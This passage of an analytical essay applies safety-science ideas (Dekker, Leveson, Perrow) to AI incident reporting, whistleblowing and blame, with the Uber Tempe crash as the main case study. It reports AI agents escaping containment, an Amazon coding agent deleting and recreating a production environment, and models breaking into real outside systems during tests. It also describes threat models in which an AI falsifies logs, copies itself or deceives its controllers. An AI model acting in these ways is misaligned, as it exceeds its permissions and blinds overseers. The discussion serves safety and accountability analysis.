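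TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, raises a more basic objection. The SAFE draft lets regulators and injured parties keep their legal rights, so evidence a company preserves for the exchange could later help someone sue it. Pilots who report to ASRS get some protection from penalties, while a company that reports to SAFE gets confidentiality at most. The lack of protection is better for injured parties, but it removes much of the incentive that made ASRS work.

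One of Accascina's readers, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after a summer in which AI agents had escaped. Flores added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft in the wrong place without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learned of the AI incidents only when the companies chose to disclose them. This is not quite right, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself before OpenAI disclosed it. But a company may be the only one to notice an incident that stays within its own systems. OpenAI has since published six more incidents and its own framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*), which puts more on the public record, but on terms the company sets for itself.

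### What companies must report

Lawmakers have meanwhile begun to compel reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the law covers four kinds of event:

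- death or injury that results when someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights
- death or injury that results when a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version tied its definition of a safety incident to critical harm, meaning 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to *New York RAISE Act*, from the payments news site The Paypers (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report safety incidents starting in January 2027, and fines will reach $1 million for a first violation. California's law also protects whistleblowers.

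The skipped safety test is not on the list, since nobody died and no model deceived anyone. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that California officials said the much more serious Hugging Face breach did not qualify either. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities about that breach. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the company did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, perhaps partly because the scope of the European duty is unclear. Both laws therefore leave it to people to report most near misses voluntarily.

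GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses too, including those that occur in training and internal use. It also recommends piloting safe harbours, which are rules that spare a company some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* made a similar proposal in 2024.

Protecting a company with a safe harbour of this kind is different from protecting an employee. Dekker's argument for leniency applies to people working in conditions they did not choose, such as the tester with two days for a four-day test. It does not excuse the company, which chose the schedule. Aviation also makes this distinction. A pilot can report a mistake to NASA in confidence, but airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator.

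The case for sparing companies therefore has to rest only on the hope that leniency will encourage them to reveal failures that nobody would otherwise discover. That hope may justify barring regulators from using a voluntary near-miss report against the company that filed it. It is a poor reason to cancel the claims of people harmed by an incident, or to waive the penalty for concealing an incident that the law requires the company to report. A fine for failing to report also encourages candour, without forgiving whatever caused the incident.

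### When internal reporting fails

If the safety office ignores the engineer, or the head of product controls it, the engineer can give up or go to someone outside the company. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at what happened to people who went outside. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organization that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. For each case, they used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organization and what happened.

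At least 90 per cent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organization they reported. Retaliation clearly followed in 57 per cent of cases, or 67 per cent if unclear cases are included. Harassment was the most common form, followed by unjust dismissal, and four whistleblowers received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of about half. Before coming forward, at least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on what they said.

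Half of the people in the sample first reported the problem inside their organization, but at least 83 per cent made their last report to someone outside. For the half who started inside, this fits the view that people go outside after internal channels have failed them, and Beri and Baker cite an independent study with the same pattern. The other half went outside at once, so a company with a better internal channel would not necessarily have heard from them first.

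Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample consists of famous cases in which the whistleblower got information out, and leaves out people who tried and failed or stayed silent. Retaliation may have helped make some of these cases famous, which would inflate the retaliation figure. The study therefore cannot establish how often an AI engineer would suffer for speaking up. But potential whistleblowers know the famous cases best, so these probably affect their decisions more than an unknown average does.

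AI companies publish little about their own reporting channels. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only four, those of Anthropic, G42, OpenAI and xAI, explicitly described a way to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Microsoft's and Magic's were ambiguous. The frameworks of Amazon, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia did not mention one, although these companies may have channels that they do not describe there. Anthropic's employees have three main channels for safety concerns, including an anonymous one for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. xAI also lets employees report anonymously if the company departs from its risk framework.

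An anonymous channel would help the engineer with the skipped test only to a limited extent, because few people may have known about the test and managers could guess who reported it. Wei and Heim note that people still fear being identified even in anonymous systems, and that anonymity makes it harder for investigators to ask follow-up questions. Dobbe's first step, keeping the process separate from performance reviews, addresses what happens once managers have guessed. A company could publish how it keeps the two separate.

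Beri and Baker recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers that would protect them from retaliation, accept anonymous tips and pay rewards modelled on the US financial regulators' schemes, which pay 10 to 30 per cent of the penalty resulting from a tip. This is far from no-fault reporting, because whistleblowers are rewarded only if there is a penalty. But it is compatible with a just culture as long as the penalty falls on the company and not on a tester who ran out of time.

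### Whom does a just culture protect?

Blaming every failure on the system may excuse the people who run it as well as those who work in it. A company could attribute a skipped test to "schedule pressure" without mentioning that the head of product set the schedule. This is the most serious objection to just culture in AI companies, where a few executives decide how much time and money safety work gets.

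Citing a 2015 paper by Dekker and Leveson, Dobbe writes that system safety has produced more effective ways to organize individual responsibility, though critics sometimes misread it as a way to move accountability from people to the system. Dobbe adds that system safety works best alongside programmes that encourage people to share safety information, as in healthcare and aviation.

The reply holds if the people held accountable include those who designed the system. In the invented case, the reviewers have found a specific decision to allow two days for a four-day test, and they can ask who made it, what that person knew, and who will change it before the next release. An investigation that stopped at the tester would not have reached the head of product. But if the head of product knew that the test needed four days and released the model anyway, a promise to plan better next time is not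 enough. Eurocontrol's definition of just culture excludes gross negligence from protection to allow for such cases, and the usual reasons for leniency are weaker for someone who knew the test was too short and had the power to delay the release.

Dobbe concedes that safety methods can "redraw, solidify and impose power relationships", and wants vulnerable people and communities to take part in decisions. The three steps do not include them, because the impartial views come only from across the organization. The people who use the released model also had an interest in the skipped test, so a company could include someone to represent them when it decides who chooses the reviewers.

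## Blaming users and operators, and the systems approach of Leveson and Perrow

When an automated system fails, people often blame the person who was supposed to be watching it. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in unusual detail, so it is a good case for comparing Dekker's ideas with those of Leveson and Perrow.

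### The crash in Tempe

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

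The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if doing so would only make a collision less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down, and looked up only a second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time.

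Uber had removed several protections. About five months earlier, it had stopped sending a second employee in each car, which let it test more cars. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. It filmed its operators but rarely looked at the footage. It had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

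The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly under the influence of drugs.

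### Four explanations of one crash

On the old view of human error, the operator caused the crash by breaking a rule she knew, and the remedy is discipline. Uber had already tried this between April 2017 and February 2018, when it caught 18 operators using their phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Discipline might have worked better if Uber had checked the footage more often, but that would have meant changing how both managers and operators worked.

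Under Dekker's new view, an investigator first asks why her conduct made sense to her. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, nobody had ever reprimanded her, and Uber had given her a performance award. She was alone in a car that nearly always drove itself. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to Dekker's language when he called the actions of both the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", as quoted in TTNews' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture*.

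On this view, the remedy is to give people a job they can do. Uber later restored the second employee, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds. But complacency better explains why an operator's mind would wander than why this one had a television show running for the whole trip. The 18 earlier cases suggest that the job made phone use tempting, which helps explain her choice but doesn't make it acceptable.

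Visual Expert, a specialist website, finds it surprising that the NTSB accepted the research on monitoring and still named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The NTSB reasoned that she would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been watching. The same reasoning applies to Uber's decision to switch off the Volvo's automatic braking. In Volvo's simulations, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research organization's track test also suggested that the system would have helped. Evidence of what would have prevented the crash therefore cannot explain why the NTSB called the operator's inattention the probable cause and treated Uber's decision as part of the background.

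Leveson's approach starts with a limit that the system must enforce, which here is that the car must not hit people, wherever they cross. In her safety control structure, each level should have helped enforce it. The software depended on the operator to act in an emergency, but the operator relied on it to drive. Managers relied on both and seldom looked at the recordings that would have shown the problem. Above them, Arizona did not review test plans before allowing cars on the road, and the federal regulator asked only for voluntary safety reports, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, though 62 had permits to test in California alone.

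Under Leveson's approach, Uber would have had to show what would replace the second employee and the Volvo's automatic braking before removing either, and regulators would have had to check. This explanation covers more of the facts than the others and leads to the most specific remedies, several of which the NTSB recommended. It is less helpful on why each removal seemed reasonable to Uber, which Dekker's account of drift helps explain. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, suggested that Uber had dropped the second employee partly because "everything was going so well".

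Perrow's theory fits the crash less well. Some of the interactions were complex, since Uber delayed braking to deal with false alarms and disabled the Volvo's automatic braking to deal with radar interference, which together left the operator as the only protection. At 45 mph there was also little time to recover. But a normal accident involves interactions that operators do not understand, and Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. By December 2018 Uber had solved the radar problem, and in its own simulation newer software braked in time to prevent the crash. It is hard to call the accident unavoidable when the company could fix so much of its cause within a year. Perrow's emphasis on tight coupling does support Uber's later decision to test at no more than 25 mph.

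### The human in the loop

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. The name comes from the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, but here the nearest human protects the technology by taking the blame. Elish draws on Perrow and Vaughan, and the idea complements Dekker's new view by addressing how the operator came to be held responsible after the failure.

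One of Elish's main cases is Three Mile Island, where newspapers blamed human error even though the instruments had misled the operators. The Uber operator fits the term less well, because she had real control over the car for a few seconds and could have braked. However, people do her kind of job badly.

Dobbe uses the Uber crash to illustrate the fourth of Leveson's lessons, that operator error is a product of the environment in which it occurs. Uber's software left its operator about a second for a single decisive action. Dobbe draws on Dekker to explain that investigators keep blaming operators because of hindsight bias, and to warn that stricter procedures may make a system less safe. Leveson's alternative is to design systems so that operators have more than one way to prevent an accident, can act in small steps, and can notice and reverse their mistakes.

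This matters for regulation because lawmakers often require human oversight of AI. Dobbe cites critics who fear that such oversight will "rubber-stamp" harmful systems and leave frontline workers to take the blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about the "human in the loop", the person who is supposed to check an AI system's output. It gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug, where people blame the nurse who failed to catch the mistake. The paper traces the practice of blaming users to early factories, whose owners blamed injuries on workers' misuse of machines until designers began to build in guards.

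Kroll and colleagues call the Uber operator a moral crumple zone and note that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, but they leave out the television show she was streaming. The case for shared responsibility does not depend on this omission, and it is more convincing when writers admit that she broke a rule Uber had dismissed others for breaking.

*Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, a 2024 paper by Dekker and the engineer David Woods, is about automation that cannot detect whether its model of the world is correct. The paper examines two fatal aviation accidents in which a system responded correctly to a situation that did not exist. Uber's software had a similar problem because it could not anticipate people crossing outside crosswalks. A person can hardly correct such a system without some sign that its model is wrong. Kroll and colleagues cite earlier work by Dekker and Woods for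 the view that designers should help people and automation "get along", instead of giving each the tasks it does better.

### Amazon's coding agent

Amazon blamed its own staff for a recent failure involving an AI agent. In December 2025 part of Amazon Web Services, its cloud business, went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon said that the cause was user error and that the involvement of AI was a coincidence. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes its explanation that the problem was "misconfigured access controls, not AI", and that Kiro needs permission before acting unless users change the settings.

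Access controls are part of the environment in which engineers work, so "user error" is an odd name for the problem, even if Amazon is right that the same permissions would have let a person do the same damage. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools had an operator's permissions and nobody had to review their changes. Amazon blamed a user, but it then made such reviews mandatory, which is the kind of change to the system that Dekker would have advised. Fortune (2026) later reported that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the incidents.

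Outsiders can rarely test such explanations. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found formal responses to only 48. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses, so knowing who was responsible did not reliably lead to accountability. The database depends on media reports and is not a representative sample. Richards and colleagues also point out that Carl Macrae was able to identify 24 sources of risk in his study of the Tempe crash because public investigators had published so much about it. The Amazon outage had no such public investigation.

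### The wider borrowing from Leveson and Perrow

AI writers also take ideas from safety science that aren't about operators, and most of these come from Leveson and Perrow. Dobbe applies five more of Leveson's lessons to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application to AI |
|---|---|
| Reliable parts do not make a system safe. | A crime-prediction model can pass fairness tests and still lead to discrimination when biased police forces use it. |
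| Accidents involve people and institutions as well as technology. | In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's design had let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk. | Designers should define what a system must never do and how they would notice. Dutch authorities lacked such safeguards when they wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. |
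| Reliable software can still be unsafe. | Large language models are so flexible that developers struggle to set safety requirements for them. |
| Systems tend to move towards higher risk, and people can detect this. | Audits, investigations and incident reports should show how a system changes in use. |

The lesson about software reveals a difficulty with Leveson's whole approach, which depends on stating in advance what a system must not do. This is easier for a car than for a model that people use for almost anything. Dobbe acknowledges that AI's flexibility makes Leveson's methods hard to apply, and suggests that they could also help people decide when not to use AI.

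An earlier paper, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), drew on Perrow to argue that as AI takes on larger and more complex roles, operators will understand the surrounding systems less and normal accidents will become more common. Williams and Yampolskiy extended this argument to safety tools, since software that explains an AI system's failures can mislead people when it is wrong, as the gauges did at Three Mile Island. They also described organizations drifting away from their procedures, an idea they took from the accident researcher Scott Snook, not from Dekker. They assumed that AI could do harm only through powers people put directly in its control, which now looks wrong because AI agents have since escaped containment during tests.

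Kroll and colleagues draw on all four theorists. Dekker contributes only a phrase about drift and the point about helping people and automation work together. Vaughan, Perrow and Leveson provide most of the framework, which the paper uses to identify recurring hazards such as constant rush and the suppression of bad news. Its most practical example comes from the technology industry. Companies that run large online services often agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and delay new features once they exceed it. Managers can override the limit, but companies deliberately make this difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this works because reliability serves the company's long-term interest. Where safety conflicts with that interest, they think outside pressure is needed, for example from regulation.

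People who disagree about which AI risks deserve attention also draw on the same theorists. Kroll and colleagues reject questions about existential risk from hypothetical future AI, which they think distract from harms in real systems, and they accuse the people who study it of ignoring safety science. But a 2026 essay that shares its title with Leveson's book, *Engineering a Safer World*, applies her work to loss of control over AI and counts human extinction among the possible disasters. Its author did similar risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Hendrycks's textbook also uses Leveson, Perrow and Dekker to discuss existential risk, so the accusation is too broad. Leveson's theory can help explain how a failure might spread through a system, but not how likely AI is to become capable of causing the worst failures.

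### When AI acts on its controllers

The essay breaks control down into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and asks how each could fail. A company that runs an AI system senses what the system is doing mainly through logs, so falsified logs would blind the company. A regulator may have good information but too few staff to understand it. If an AI system copied itself to other computers, both the company and society would find it harder to act. The essay describes loss of control as a series of breaches that make further breaches easier, and says there may be no single decisive moment.

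One objection to applying Leveson's theory to AI is that a capable AI system could "act back" on any level of the control structure by deceiving its users, sabotaging research or lobbying against regulation. A jackscrew wears out, but it does not try to influence the mechanics who inspect it. The essay accepts this difference and argues that it makes safety partly a problem of security against an adversary. It also proposes using AI to strengthen the controllers, for example with tools that trace what AI systems have done or protect people from manipulation.

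The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the controlled process in Leveson's model includes companies, which have always tried to influence their regulators. The new concern is that the product itself might do so. The proposed answer is also weak, because an AI system that guards against another may share its flaws, particularly if the same company trained both. Perrow's warning that safety devices add interactions applies here too. AI may help detect failures, but people also need a means of control that would still work if both systems failed together.

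### Is an AI agent an operator or a component?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an account of cybersecurity tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic said someone had misconfigured the tests, giving the models internet access although their instructions described a simulation. It also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

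None of the works discussed here addresses whether such an agent is an operator, whose conduct needs explaining, or a component that malfunctioned, but their theories suggest treating it as an operator. In Leveson's model, as Dobbe presents it, a controller can be human or automated, and accidents often happen when its picture of the situation is wrong. The question Dekker would ask about a pilot therefore also applies to the models in the misconfigured test: what did the situation look like from the inside? Part of the answer is that the models had been given a false description of it, which makes the incidents similar to what Dekker and Woods call "wrong, strong, and silent" automation.

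The comparison with a pilot does not extend to motives. Dekker's new view presumes that people generally want to do their jobs well, which is reasonable for mechanics and pilots. Investigators cannot safely presume this of an AI model, because they also need to find out whether training has given it acceptable goals. Explaining why an action made sense to the model might reveal the fault that needs correcting.

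The case against the old view is also somewhat weaker for AI models, because retraining a model can change how every copy of it behaves, whereas dismissing one tired mechanic leaves the next one with the same schedule. But a retrained model could still face another badly configured test and fail in a different way, so investigators need to examine both the agent and its environment, as Anthropic did.

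Williams and Yampolskiy argue that punishing an AI system would be meaningless, so the blame has to fall on a person or a company. Otherwise, blaming a "rogue" model could protect its developer, just as blaming a user protects the technology. Both problems Anthropic named lead back to people, namely those who set up the tests and those who trained the models.
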